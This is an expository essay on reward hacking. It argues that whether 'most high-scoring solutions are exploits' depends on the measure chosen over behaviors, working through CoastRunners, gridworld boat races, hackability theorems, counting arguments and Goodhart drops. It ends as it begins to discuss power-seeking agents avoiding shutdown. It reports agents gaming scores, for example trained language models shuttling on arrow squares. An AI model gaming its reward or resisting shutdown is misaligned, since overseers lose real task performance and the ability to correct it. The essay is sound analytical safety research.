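# What "most high-scoring solutions are exploits" means: the choice of measure over behaviors

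## What is being counted, and why it needs a weighting

Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, is behavior that earns a system a high score without doing what the designer of the score wanted. One of the best-known cases comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximize points using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts toward the ones that bring more reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent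 more than human players.

We have to count behaviors before we can say that most ways of scoring highly in a game like CoastRunners are exploits, like the one in the lagoon, and that properly finishing the race is the exception. The game does not come with a list of them, and if someone drew one up, we would still have to decide whether every entry should carry the same weight.

### Behaviors, scores and exploits

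A *behavior*, or policy, written $\pi$, is what a system does in every situation that can arise in the task. In CoastRunners, it specifies how to steer for every arrangement of boats and targets, not just those in one recorded run. The *score* is the number that training, search or evolution maximizes as a proxy for what the designer wants. A high-scoring behavior is an *intended solution* if it does what the designer wanted and an *exploit* if it does not. Low-scoring behaviors, such as drifting without hitting any targets, are neither.

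*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small grid games for testing agents. Each game has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that the designers treat as the ground truth. Few real tasks come with such a function. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from welcome to unwelcome and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

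Where someone draws that line can change the count completely. The Gridworlds suite also has a boat race, on a ring of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives the rules: every move loses 1 point, entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction earns 3, and a hidden return rewards each clockwise move and penalizes each counterclockwise one. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives an agent 20 moves on this board, starting from a corner. A boat that keeps going around the ring enters an arrow square on every other move, ten times in total, and finishes with 30 − 20 = 10 points. A boat that moves on and off the first arrow square also enters it ten times and gets the same score.

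Other behaviors earn the same top score as those two boats. If we leave out moves into walls and ignore differences in situations that never arise, each behavior is a sequence of 20 clockwise or counterclockwise moves. The maximum of 10 points requires a clockwise move at every odd-numbered step and leaves the even-numbered steps free, so $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences reach it. Exactly one of them never steps back, and exactly one makes no net progress. A designer who counts any sequence with a step back as an exploit finds 1,023 exploits, while one who counts only sequences with no net progress finds one. Both give every sequence equal weight, so their counts differ only because they define "exploit" differently.

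### The exploit share

Suppose the line between exploit and intended solution is settled. The other ingredient is a *measure*, written $\mu$: a rule that gives every set of behaviors a weight, in such a way that the weights of non-overlapping sets add up. Counting is a measure, and so are length and volume. When the weights total 1 it is a *probability measure*. Choose also a threshold $\tau$, the score at which a behavior starts to count as high-scoring. The *exploit share* is then

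$$\text{exploit share} = \frac{\mu(\text{exploits scoring at least } \tau)}{\mu(\text{all behaviors scoring at least } \tau)}.$$

If $\mu$ is a probability measure, this is an ordinary conditional probability, the chance that a behavior drawn according to $\mu$ is an exploit, given that it scores at least $\tau$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the general ratio, which requires a denominator greater than zero. It also notes that the axioms of probability do not fix the starting weights, beyond giving 1 to the set of all possibilities and 0 to the empty set. Any particular $\mu$ therefore has to be chosen on other grounds.

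The exploit share also depends on the threshold $\tau$. According to OpenAI, circling in the lagoon in CoastRunners earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course in the normal way. If $\tau$ is above the best score from a normal finish, no normal finish qualifies, and the exploit share is 100% under every measure that gives the qualifying behaviors any weight. (A boat that circles for a while and then crosses the line is a borderline case of the kind just described.) If $\tau$ is lower, normal finishes qualify too, and the share depends on $\mu$. So a claim about the very best scores in CoastRunners doesn't need a measure. The gridworld race needs one even for the very best scores, because laps and shuttling tie for the maximum.

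### Existence, share and prediction

Saying that exploits are common can mean that an exploit exists, that exploits make up most high-scoring behavior, or that training will probably produce one. These claims need different evidence.

A single example is enough to prove that exploits exist, so that claim needs no measure over behaviors. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a general existence result. It calls a proxy reward, which is the score actually used, and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that the proxy rates $\pi'$ above $\pi$ while the true reward rates $\pi$ above $\pi'$. If policies may choose their actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem guarantees that at least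 one pair of policies is reversed in this way, but it doesn't estimate how much of policy space such reversals occupy, and the paper deliberately assumes nothing about the route that training takes through that space.

Their condition also differs a little from the definition of an exploit above, because a proxy can be unhackable in their sense and still fail to separate the intended solution from other solutions. In their example of a household robot, the owner values three clean rooms equally, but the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. Skalse and colleagues show that this pair is unhackable, since no improvement on the proxy makes the house worse. Yet a robot that cleans those two rooms and leaves the kitchen dirty still gets the full proxy score, and an owner who wanted all three rooms clean would call that an exploit.

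The claim that most high-scoring solutions are exploits needs a measure $\mu$, and lists of known exploits do not supply one. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020 and wrote of the "sheer number of ways" in which an agent can game an objective. Their list is good evidence that many exploits exist, but little evidence about their share of high-scoring solutions, because it covers only the numerator of the fraction. The denominator also includes the ways the same systems could have scored well by doing the task, and nobody catalogues those.

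Experimenters often avoid the difficulty by measuring what one particular agent does. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests agents in text games, defines an agent's hack rate as the expected fraction of its trajectories in which it triggers at least one known hack. This uses an explicit measure, the distribution of trajectories that the agent produces in that environment. The hack rate is still not an exploit share, because its denominator includes low-scoring trajectories. It also depends on the unit being counted, because one trajectory can contain several games played in a row, and a hack in any of them makes the whole trajectory count as hacked.

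The prediction claim requires facts about the training itself. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of four sizes on the visible reward of the gridworld boat race, and models of every size ended up shuttling. The two largest finished with about 22 visible points and a hidden score near 0. A different, much bigger model, tested without this training, went round the track and earned about 24 visible points and 48 hidden ones. Laps and shuttling earn nearly the same visible reward, so that reward alone cannot explain why the trained models shuttled. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to exploration, since the models found the shuttle immediately and never sampled a full lap.

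Even a well-defined share, measured just before training, does not settle what training will do. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) assembled 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems, sorted the sampled answers into correct, hacking and other, and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. A model that hacked more often at the outset could take substantially longer to reach that point than one that hacked less often. The same starting model reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate.

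### A ten-move game under four weightings

A small game illustrates the role of $\mu$. Let a behavior be a string of 10 moves, each of them A or B. The string of ten B's is the intended solution and scores 10. Any string that starts with AAA enters a loop and also scores 10. Every other string scores 0. Of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ strings, one is the intended solution, $2^7 = 128$ are exploits, and 895 score 0. Any threshold $\tau$ above 0 and up to 10 gives the same 129 high-scoring strings.

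**Equal weight on strings** is plain counting. People usually defend it by the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no reason favors one of them. With this weighting, the exploit share is 128/129, or 99.2%.

Now let the system act at random, as real trained agents generally do. Skalse and colleagues define a stationary policy as a distribution over actions in each state. The simplest version for this game plays B with the same probability $p$ at every move. Its chance of entering the loop is $(1-p)^3$ and its chance of completing the intended route is $p^{10}$, so its expected score is

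$$10\left[(1-p)^3 + p^{10}\right].$$

Two groups of these policies have an expected score of at least 9: those with $p$ below about 0.0345, which nearly always loop, and those with $p$ above about 0.9895, which nearly always finish. Both groups are infinite, and they are the same size, because stretching the shorter interval matches its points one to one with those of the longer. Counting policies therefore cannot show that either group makes up most of the high-scoring policies.

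Giving each policy equal weight doesn't work either. In a continuum, equal probabilities for single points are all zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and the exploit share becomes 0/0. Equal weights also fail for an infinite list, such as a list of all computer programs. Under the standard axioms, the total is infinite if every entry has the same positive weight and zero if every entry has weight zero. Useful weights apply to ranges of policies, and someone has to choose how to distribute the weight over them. One choice is length along the $p$ axis, which gives the looping policies about 77% of the high-scoring total.

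**Uniform weight on $p$.** The same even spread also induces weights on the original strings. Draw $p$ uniformly from [0,1], let the policy play, and see which string comes out. The weights of the two kinds of high-scoring string are

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^3\,dp = \frac14, \qquad \int_0^1 p^{10}\,dp = \frac1{11},$$

and the exploit share is $\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/11} = \frac{11}{15}$, or 73%. (The 77% above weighted whole policies that do well on average, whereas this figure weights single strings that score 10.)

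The figure drops from 99.2% because a uniform $p$ makes every number of B's from 0 to 10 equally likely, and strings with the same number of B's split that number's weight of 1/11 equally. The intended string is the only one with ten B's, so it keeps the full 1/11. The exploit AAABBBBBBB has seven B's, as do 119 other strings, so it gets 1/1,320. Under equal counting, each of the two had 1/1,024. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap favored a measure of this form, $m^*$, for inductive reasoning. It gives equal weight to each composition and divides that weight among its arrangements, which favors uniform arrangements over mixed ones.

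**Equal weight on the two constant policies.** Suppose the system can only learn to always choose A or always choose B. Always choosing A makes it loop, and always choosing B makes it finish. If each policy gets half the weight, the exploit share is 50%.

Finally, let $\mu$ be the distribution of strings from a starting policy with $p = 0.95$. This policy already strongly favors B, perhaps because it learned from people who took the intended route. It enters the loop with probability $0.05^3 = 0.000125$ and completes the route with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$. The exploit share is about 0.02%, and gradient ascent on the expected score would push $p$ further toward 1.

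Counting strings equally also assumes a starting policy, as in this last case. The policy is to toss a fair coin at each move, so $p = 0.5$. The exploit share falls below half once $p$ passes roughly 0.70.

### Count times average weight

The rules of the game and the number of exploits stayed fixed throughout, while the exploit share ran from 99.2% down to 0.02%. A short identity separates the part that counting supplies from the part that it leaves out. Let $N_E$ be the number of high-scoring exploits and $N_I$ the number of intended solutions, both finite, and let $\bar w_E$ and $\bar w_I$ be the average weights that $\mu$ gives to a member of each group. A group's total weight is its size times its average weight, so $\mu(E) = N_E\,\bar w_E$ and $\mu(I) = N_I\,\bar w_I$. Dividing one by the other gives the exploit odds:

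$$\frac{\mu(E)}{\mu(I)} = \frac{N_E}{N_I} \times \frac{\bar w_E}{\bar w_I}.$$

The odds that a high-scoring solution is an exploit are the number of exploits divided by the number of non-exploits, times the ratio of their average weights. Odds of $r$ to 1 correspond to an exploit share of $r/(1+r)$.

In the ten-move game, the ratio of numbers is 128 under every weighting. For the uniform $p$, the exploits have a total weight of 1/4, or 1/512 each on average, and the intended string has 1/11. The ratio of averages is 11/512, so the odds are 128 × 11/512 = 2.75 and the exploits' share is 2.75/3.75 = 73%, as before. With the two constant policies, the string of ten A's has weight 1/2, the other 127 exploits have none, and the intended string has the remaining 1/2. The average exploit then has weight 1/256, so the odds are 1.

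| Weighting | Ratio of numbers | Ratio of average weights | Exploit odds | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on strings | 128 | 1 | 128 | 99.2% |
| Uniform $p$ | 128 | 0.0215 | 2.75 | 73% |
| Two constant policies | 128 | 0.0078 | 1 | 50% |
| Starting policy, $p = 0.95$ | 128 | 0.0000016 | 0.00021 | 0.02% |

The count is still useful once solutions are weighted. If exploits outnumber the intended solution 128 to 1, they hold the majority unless the intended solution has more than 128 times the weight of an average exploit. Someone who denies that majority needs a reason to expect a weight ratio that large. But the count doesn't show that the ratio is smaller, so someone who asserts the majority needs a reason too.

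A larger count still needs a weighting. If the game lasts 20 moves under the same rules, the intended route is twenty B's and AAA still opens the loop. Exploits now outnumber the intended solution by $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ to 1, a lead 1,024 times as large as before. Under the uniform $p$, the exploit share rises only from 73% to 84%. The two constant policies still give 50%. Under the starting policy with $p = 0.95$, the share rises from 0.02% to a little over 0.03%, because such a policy would hardly ever play almost all of the extra strings.

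## Counting every behavior equally

If every string counts equally, exploits make up 99.2% of the high-scoring solutions in the ten-move game. Entering the loop requires only three specific moves, while the intended solution requires all ten, and each move that a solution leaves open doubles the number of strings that count as that solution.

### Constraints and free choices

The same arithmetic works for other finite tasks. Suppose a behavior picks one of $k$ actions in each of $n$ situations. A solution that fixes the action in $c$ of those situations leaves the other $n-c$ free, so it comes in $k^{n-c}$ variants. If an exploit fixes $c_E$ actions and the intended solution fixes $c_I$, the ratio of their numbers is

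$$\frac{N_E}{N_I} = \frac{k^{\,n-c_E}}{k^{\,n-c_I}} = k^{\,c_I-c_E}.$$

The number of situations cancels. What uniform counting measures, on an exponential scale, is how many more constraints one solution imposes than the other.

Suppose a board has 20 squares with four possible moves on each, and a policy names one move per square. The intended solution is a circuit through all 20 squares, which fixes every move, so exactly one policy follows it. An agent that shuttles between the first two squares uses only two of its 20 moves. The other 18 can be anything, so there are $4^{18}$, or about 69 billion, shuttling policies. Nobody watching the game could tell them apart, because the agent never reaches the squares where they differ.

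The count can also favor the intended solution. Some exploits depend on a bug that only an exact series of actions will trigger. If triggering the bug takes 12 exact actions and doing the task properly takes 5, proper solutions outnumber exploits by $k^7$ to 1.

The best argument for counting every behavior equally is that designers usually want many things and score few of them. CoastRunners gave points for hitting targets, but anyone who sets up a boat race also wants the boats to follow the course and finish. The intended solution has to meet these unscored requirements, while an exploit can violate them. If there are four possible actions per situation, fixing the action in ten more situations makes the intended solution about a million times rarer among all possible behaviors. The exact factor depends on the task, but the intended solution is rarer whenever it carries the extra constraints.

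Some people extend this reasoning to whole minds. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes several versions, including the claim that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) would do nothing that humans find worthwhile, since that function is unlikely to match human preferences by chance. This is hard to dispute for random draws, but Gyges objects that neither engineers nor evolution work that way. Chance would almost never assemble the eye's green-sensitive protein from scratch, but it is fairly easy to get by modifying the red-sensitive one, which is about 96% similar.

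### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the method to a question whose answer is already known, which is whether neural networks *overfit*, meaning that they do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. In their parody, a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can output almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

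Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits, from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022). There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums, right or wrong, to every pair, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ functions in all. The training set had 992 problems. Requiring the right answers on those leaves

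$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

functions that fit the training data perfectly. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the proportion of these that also get more than half of the test problems right, and found it too small for standard high-precision software. (Logarithms put it at around 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ if the test covers every unseen pair.)

The proportion is so small because weighting all functions equally makes the answers to different problems independent. Among the functions that fit all 992 training problems, each of the 19,999 possible answers to any other problem is equally common. A function drawn at random from them has an expected accuracy of 1/19,999, or 0.005%, on unseen problems. Even if the training set had 99 million problems, the expected accuracy on the remaining million would still be 0.005%.

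The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gets the same result with ravens. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and that the 100 observed so far are all black. If every coloring that fits the observations is equally likely, the chance that all 1,000 are black is $1/2^{900}$, a decimal that starts with 270 zeros. Schwarz concludes that a simple-minded use of equal weights is incompatible with learning from experience.

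Belrose and Pope point out that real networks trained on the addition task do generalize. Even 1% accuracy on unseen sums would be 200 times what uniform counting predicts. Uniform counting also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, provided that the starting weights and learning rate scale with the width in a particular way.

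Neural networks generalize even though they can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Huang and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by "poisoning" the training objective with a term that rewards the network for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. The researchers found such networks close to every point they checked along the path of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. In a plot that Belrose and Pope reproduce, ordinary training ends at 98.5% test accuracy, while the poisoned networks around its path all score below 53% on a task where guessing gets 50%.

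Ordinary SGD can also end up at a bad solution if it starts in the wrong place. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) trained networks first on random labels and then on the true labels. SGD then settled on solutions that fit the true labels in the training set but generalized poorly. So the generalization we usually see depends on how people normally train networks, including where training starts.

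None of these experiments measured how common the bad solutions are. A search that rewards bad generalization will find bad solutions whether they are common or rare. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) does report, however, that poisoned solutions typically occupy less volume in weight space than normal ones.

The parody refutes a specific model of training, in which every function that fits the training data is equally likely to be learned. Its premise that overfitting functions are more numerous is true, so the error must be in treating all the functions as equally likely. The parody doesn't refute the counts or measures that weight functions unequally. Several readers of the essay replied that one should count programs or parameter settings instead, because simpler functions have more of them.

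The parody also does not show that exploits are rare. An overfitting network fails on problems outside its training set, but an exploit succeeds at exactly what training rewards, so a system that generalizes well from a faulty score may go on exploiting it in new situations. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay mentions an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video game level. The agent learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin to random positions in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. Weighting all functions equally implies that the agent would act at random in any situation it had not met in training, which matches neither result.

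### Indifference under re-description

Belrose and Pope blame the parody's failure on the principle of indifference, the usual defense of equal weights. Bas van Fraassen (1989), in the chapter *Indifference*, traces the principle to a 1678 note by Leibniz and finds two rules in it. The first spreads probability evenly over the values of an unknown quantity, and the second treats separate unknown quantities as independent. Counting addition functions equally applies both, and the independence rule makes the training data useless.

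The principle has had successes. Van Fraassen's example is Buffon's needle, a problem in which someone drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, spreading probability evenly over the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line gives a probability of $1/\pi$, about 32%, that the needle crosses a line. Repeated experiments agree closely with this prediction. But the choice of description matters even for a die. As Belrose and Pope note, if we spread probability evenly over the angles at which a die can come to rest, we should expect it to often end up balanced on a corner.

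Joseph Bertrand turned this dependence into a paradox at the end of the nineteenth century. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on it) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If the chord's endpoints are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, the answer is 1/3. When the triangle is turned so that one corner sits at one endpoint, the other endpoint has to fall on the arc between the two far corners, which is a third of the circle. If the chord's distance from the center is equally likely to be anything from zero to the radius, the answer is 1/2, because the chord is longer than the side whenever it passes within half a radius of the center. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the disk, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to lie in an inner disk with half the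 radius and a quarter of the area.

In van Fraassen's simpler version, a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If the edge lengths are spread evenly, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm², and an edge of at most 1 cm means a face of at most 1 cm², so an even spread over areas gives 1/4. Volumes go up to 8 cm³, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. The answers differ, even though all three descriptions pick out the same cubes, because squaring or cubing a length turns equal intervals into unequal ones.

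The physicist E. T. Jaynes hoped that the symmetries of a problem would single out the right description. Van Fraassen applies this idea to the cubes. The answer shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, and this requires a measure that gives equal weight to equal ratios, so that 1 to 10 counts the same as 10 to 100. If we know that an edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is then $\log 2/\log 3$, or 63%. Calculating with the area of a face gives the same probability.

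The equal-ratio rule gives conflicting answers for a mixture of wine and water. If a glass holds 10 cc of the mixture, with at least 1 cc of each, the probability that at least half is water is 27% when the rule is applied to water's share of the total, but 50% when it is applied to the ratio of wine to water. Van Fraassen concludes that no rule of this kind can settle initial probabilities before we have any facts about how things came about.

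Behaviors have the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as one behavior. Suppose that in the ten-move game the system can make move B either quickly or slowly, and that the score ignores the difference. With three moves to choose from, there are $3^7$ exploits, and the intended solution comes in $2^{10}$ versions because each B can be quick or slow. Splitting B into three variants puts the exploits in the minority. If we leave B unsplit and treat all strings that enter the loop as one behavior, there is one exploit and one intended solution.

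| How the list treats moves | Intended solutions | Exploits | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of B | 1 | 128 | 99.2% |
| Two kinds of B | 1,024 | 2,187 | 68% |
| Three kinds of B | 59,049 | 16,384 | 22% |
| All looping strings merged | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In some cases, one list of options is clearly the natural one. Michael Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, imagines an unknown playing card. If all the cards are equally likely, the chance that it is the four of clubs is 1/52. Someone could get 1/6 by splitting the probability equally among "three", "four" and "something else", and then splitting the share for "four" equally between clubs and non-clubs, but nobody would find that division as natural. A boat-racing agent's behavior could be described as a list of steering commands, a route or a final position, and these alternatives are much harder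 to dismiss because engineers have good uses for all of them.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, goes further and argues that complete ignorance can't be represented by a probability distribution. On his account, a completely ignorant person believes an outcome exactly as strongly as each of the narrower outcomes that make it up. Probabilities can't work like that, because the probability of "some exploit" is the sum of the probabilities of the separate exploits. If Norton is right, someone who knows nothing about how a system came to behave as it does has no grounds for putting the exploit share at 99% or at 50%.

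### Huemer's repair

Huemer wants to keep the principle but restrict where it applies. He would assign equal probabilities at the most *explanatorily basic* level, so if one variable explains another, the values of the explaining variable are treated as equally likely. He imagines a lamp that someone switches on if they draw a red marble from a bag and off if they draw a blue or a green one. Counting lamp states gives a probability of 1/2 that the lamp is on, and counting marble colors gives 1/3. The marble's color explains the lamp's state, so his rule gives 1/3.

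The rule also gives him a way to defend learning from experience. Suppose a process produces A or B on each trial, and the first $i$ trials all gave A. Equal weight on sequences leaves the probability of another A at 1/2, however long the run. But if the process has a fixed chance $c$ of producing A, this chance explains the sequence, so Huemer spreads the probability evenly over $c$ instead:

$$P(\text{next is A}\mid i \text{ A's}) = \frac{\int_0^1 c^{\,i+1}\,dc}{\int_0^1 c^{\,i}\,dc} = \frac{i+1}{i+2}.$$

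After 98 A's in a row, the probability that the next trial gives A is 99%. The ten-move game had the same two weightings. If a fixed probability $p$ generates the moves, Huemer's rule selects the uniform weight on $p$ over the equal weight on strings, which makes the exploit share 73%.

Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, argues that the repair does not justify inferring the future from the past. Huemer's calculation assumes that the chance of A stays the same over time. On a rival hypothesis, the chance was stable until now and drops to zero from here on. Both hypotheses fit the past equally well, so no number of A's can favor one over the other. If they start with equal weight, the probability of another A tends to 1/2 as the run gets longer. Huemer could object that a sudden drop is an odd thing to expect, but he would then need a reason beyond indifference.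 Smithson also tries the most even-handed option, a uniform weight over every function from times to chances, and finds that the past again carries no information about the future, as happened with the addition functions.

Smithson adds that he doesn't see how the rule would settle the cube factory case. Van Fraassen's description doesn't specify whether the machines set the length, the area or the volume. Huemer admits that we often don't know what the most basic level is, and that science keeps discovering deeper ones. His defense of learning also needs chances that govern events rather than merely summarize them. Gallow (2023), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, argues that anyone who believes in such chances can't both match their expectations to them and spread belief evenly over every possibility they recognize.

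Huemer's rule is a reason not to count a trained policy's possible behaviors equally, because the network's weights determine what it does in every situation and so are more basic than its behavior. Belrose and Pope, who don't accept the rule, discuss whether a system's goals could be the basic variable. If an AI kept its goal in one component and a general engine for achieving goals in another, the goal would explain the behavior, and the rule would allow counting goals equally. They think that training is unlikely to produce such a design, and that talk of an AI's goals only describes patterns in what it does. Even if they are right, the weights still explain the behaviors, so behaviors are not the basic variable.

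The weights aren't basic either, since training computes them from the starting weights, the data and the update rule. Much of our ignorance disappears at that level, because a programmer normally chooses the distribution of the starting weights and we don't need a principle of indifference to supply it. But for a system that doesn't exist yet, we may not know what data, score or network design its builders will choose, and there is no obvious list of equally likely options for those.

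## Theorems that say "most" or "almost always"

A theorem that held for every score and every environment would avoid this difficulty, since it would not require listing the possibilities or deciding how likely each one is. The hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues has this form. Except in trivial cases, it guarantees that in every finite environment a proxy and a true reward rank some pair of policies differently, as long as policies may choose their actions at random.

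### A robot with two rooms to clean

A smaller version of the household robot example shows why randomness matters. The house has an attic and a kitchen, and the robot can clean or skip each room. The owner values both rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. If the robot has to do the same thing every day, it has four policies. Any switch that raises the proxy score makes the robot start cleaning the attic and, at worst, stop cleaning the kitchen. The owner is therefore never worse off, so the pair of rewards is unhackable.

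Now let the robot clean the attic with probability $p$ and the kitchen with probability $q$. The proxy value is $p$ and the true value is $p+q$. Going from $p=q=0.5$ to $p=0.6$ and $q=0.2$ raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.2, so the same two rewards are now hackable.

The general reason is geometric. A policy's value is a linear function of its visit counts, meaning how often it can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Among the visit counts that policies can achieve, each reward function therefore has one fixed direction of steepest increase. Let $u$ be that direction for the proxy and $v$ for the true reward, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. If the policy moves in the direction $u-v$, the proxy and the true reward change at the rates

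$$u\cdot(u-v)=1-\cos\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad v\cdot(u-v)=\cos\theta-1.$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the first is positive and the second is negative. For the robot, $\theta$ is 45 degrees, and moving along $u-v$ takes about 2.4 percentage points off the kitchen for every point it adds to the attic.

The argument only requires the set of policies to include every small variation on some policy, so Skalse and colleagues can extend the theorem to policies that are close to optimal, and to policies that are nearly deterministic. A finite list of policies doesn't meet this requirement. They prove that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if the robot's only decision is whether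 to clean the attic, any two reward functions that depend on that decision rank the policies in either the same order or the opposite order.

This derivation doesn't use the distribution of policies, so it can't determine the exploit share. Suppose the high-scoring policies are those that always clean the attic, and the owner counts one as an exploit if it cleans the kitchen less than half the time. If $q$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the exploit share is 50%. If the density of $q$ is proportional to $q$, the share is 25%, and if it is proportional to $1-q$, the share is 75%. The rewards are hackable in all three cases.

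We also can't infer from the theorem how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. If we draw two policies at random, with $p$ and $q$ both spread evenly, the proxy puts them in the wrong order 25% of the time. If the kitchen is worth only a hundredth as much as the attic, that falls to about 0.3%, but the rewards are still hackable.

Skalse and colleagues recognize this limit. They write that a probabilistic version of their definition could count misordered policies, but would seem to need assumptions about how likely the optimizer is to encounter each policy. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". With the two-room robot, for example, an optimizer that raises $p$ and leaves $q$ unchanged makes the house cleaner at every step.

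The reversals can also be tiny. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for world models, which are an agent's approximations of how its environment responds to actions. Apart from trivial cases, any model that fails to rank policies exactly as the real environment does will reverse some pair of them. But the paper also limits how large these reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent effectively plans 10 steps ahead, and the model misplaces at most 0.0001 of the probability after any action. Then the model's estimate of each policy's total reward is off by at most 0.01, out of a possible 10.

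### How often optimization makes things worse

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often optimizing a proxy lowers the true reward. They looked for cases where the true reward peaks and then falls as the proxy is optimized more strongly.

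The robot can produce such a drop if its time is limited. Suppose each day it cleans the attic, cleans the kitchen or rests, and the kitchen is now worth 2 to the owner and the attic 1. It starts by cleaning each room on 20% of days, for a true value of 0.6. The proxy still rewards only the attic, so optimization first turns rest days into attic days. When no rest days are left, the robot cleans the attic on 80% of days, and the true value has risen to 1.2. After that, extra attic days replace kitchen days, and the true value falls to 1 once the robot cleans the attic every day.

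Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops in the same way. The achievable visit counts form a solid with flat faces. Optimization moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along that face, which can lower the true reward. This is less likely when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions. If the kitchen were worth the same as the attic, swapping kitchen days for attic days would not hurt the owner.

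To estimate how common the drops are, they sampled small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and environments with random transition probabilities. For most of these, they drew a true reward by giving each final state a random number between 0 and 1 and every other state a random number between −1 and 0. They drew a second reward $R_1$ in the same way, set a fraction of the values to zero, and blended it with the true reward $R_0$ to make ten proxies,

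$$R_t=(1-t)R_0+tR_1,$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, which they call "common (albeit not universal)".

This percentage is the share of sampled combinations of environments and rewards. It isn't an exploit share, because it doesn't weigh behaviors against each other within a task. It also leaves out proxies whose optimization ends at a poor policy without passing through a better one, as when the two-room robot cleans the attic perfectly and never improves the kitchen.

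Karwowski and colleagues found larger drops for proxies further from the true reward, so the choice of blends affects the result. In follow-up runs on random environments, the average drop on their fitted line was near zero for close proxies and about 3% of the full range of true reward for proxies at right angles to the true reward. As an invented example that matches the 19.3% average, suppose drops occurred in 5% of cases for the closer half of the proxies and 33.6% for the more distant half. If nine-tenths of the proxies had been close ones, the overall figure would have been about 8%.

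Other choices also affect the results. Drops were smaller for agents that gave less weight to future rewards, and they seemed to vary with the type of environment. Random environments made up about 35% of the cases, only because of how many settings the researchers included. The number of states made no significant difference.

People who write scores tend to leave out something they care about or reward a convenient substitute for it, rather than drawing a random number for each state. Their mistakes could therefore lead to drops more or less often than random blends do. Pan and colleagues wrote misspecified rewards by hand for nine settings, and according to Skalse and colleagues, optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. Someone chose those nine settings too, so five in nine is no more a universal rate than 19.3% is.

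Karwowski and colleagues also prove a guarantee that needs no sampling. If we know that the true reward lies within some angle of the proxy, we can stop optimizing before *any* true reward within that angle would start to fall. In their experiments, this stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward. But it guards against the worst possible true reward, however unlikely, and stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

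### Majorities of relabelings

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count reward functions. They wanted to know whether intelligent agents would tend to keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. This can't be true for every reward function, because an agent that receives a large enough reward for being shut down will choose it. They prove that it is true for "most" reward functions, in a particular sense.

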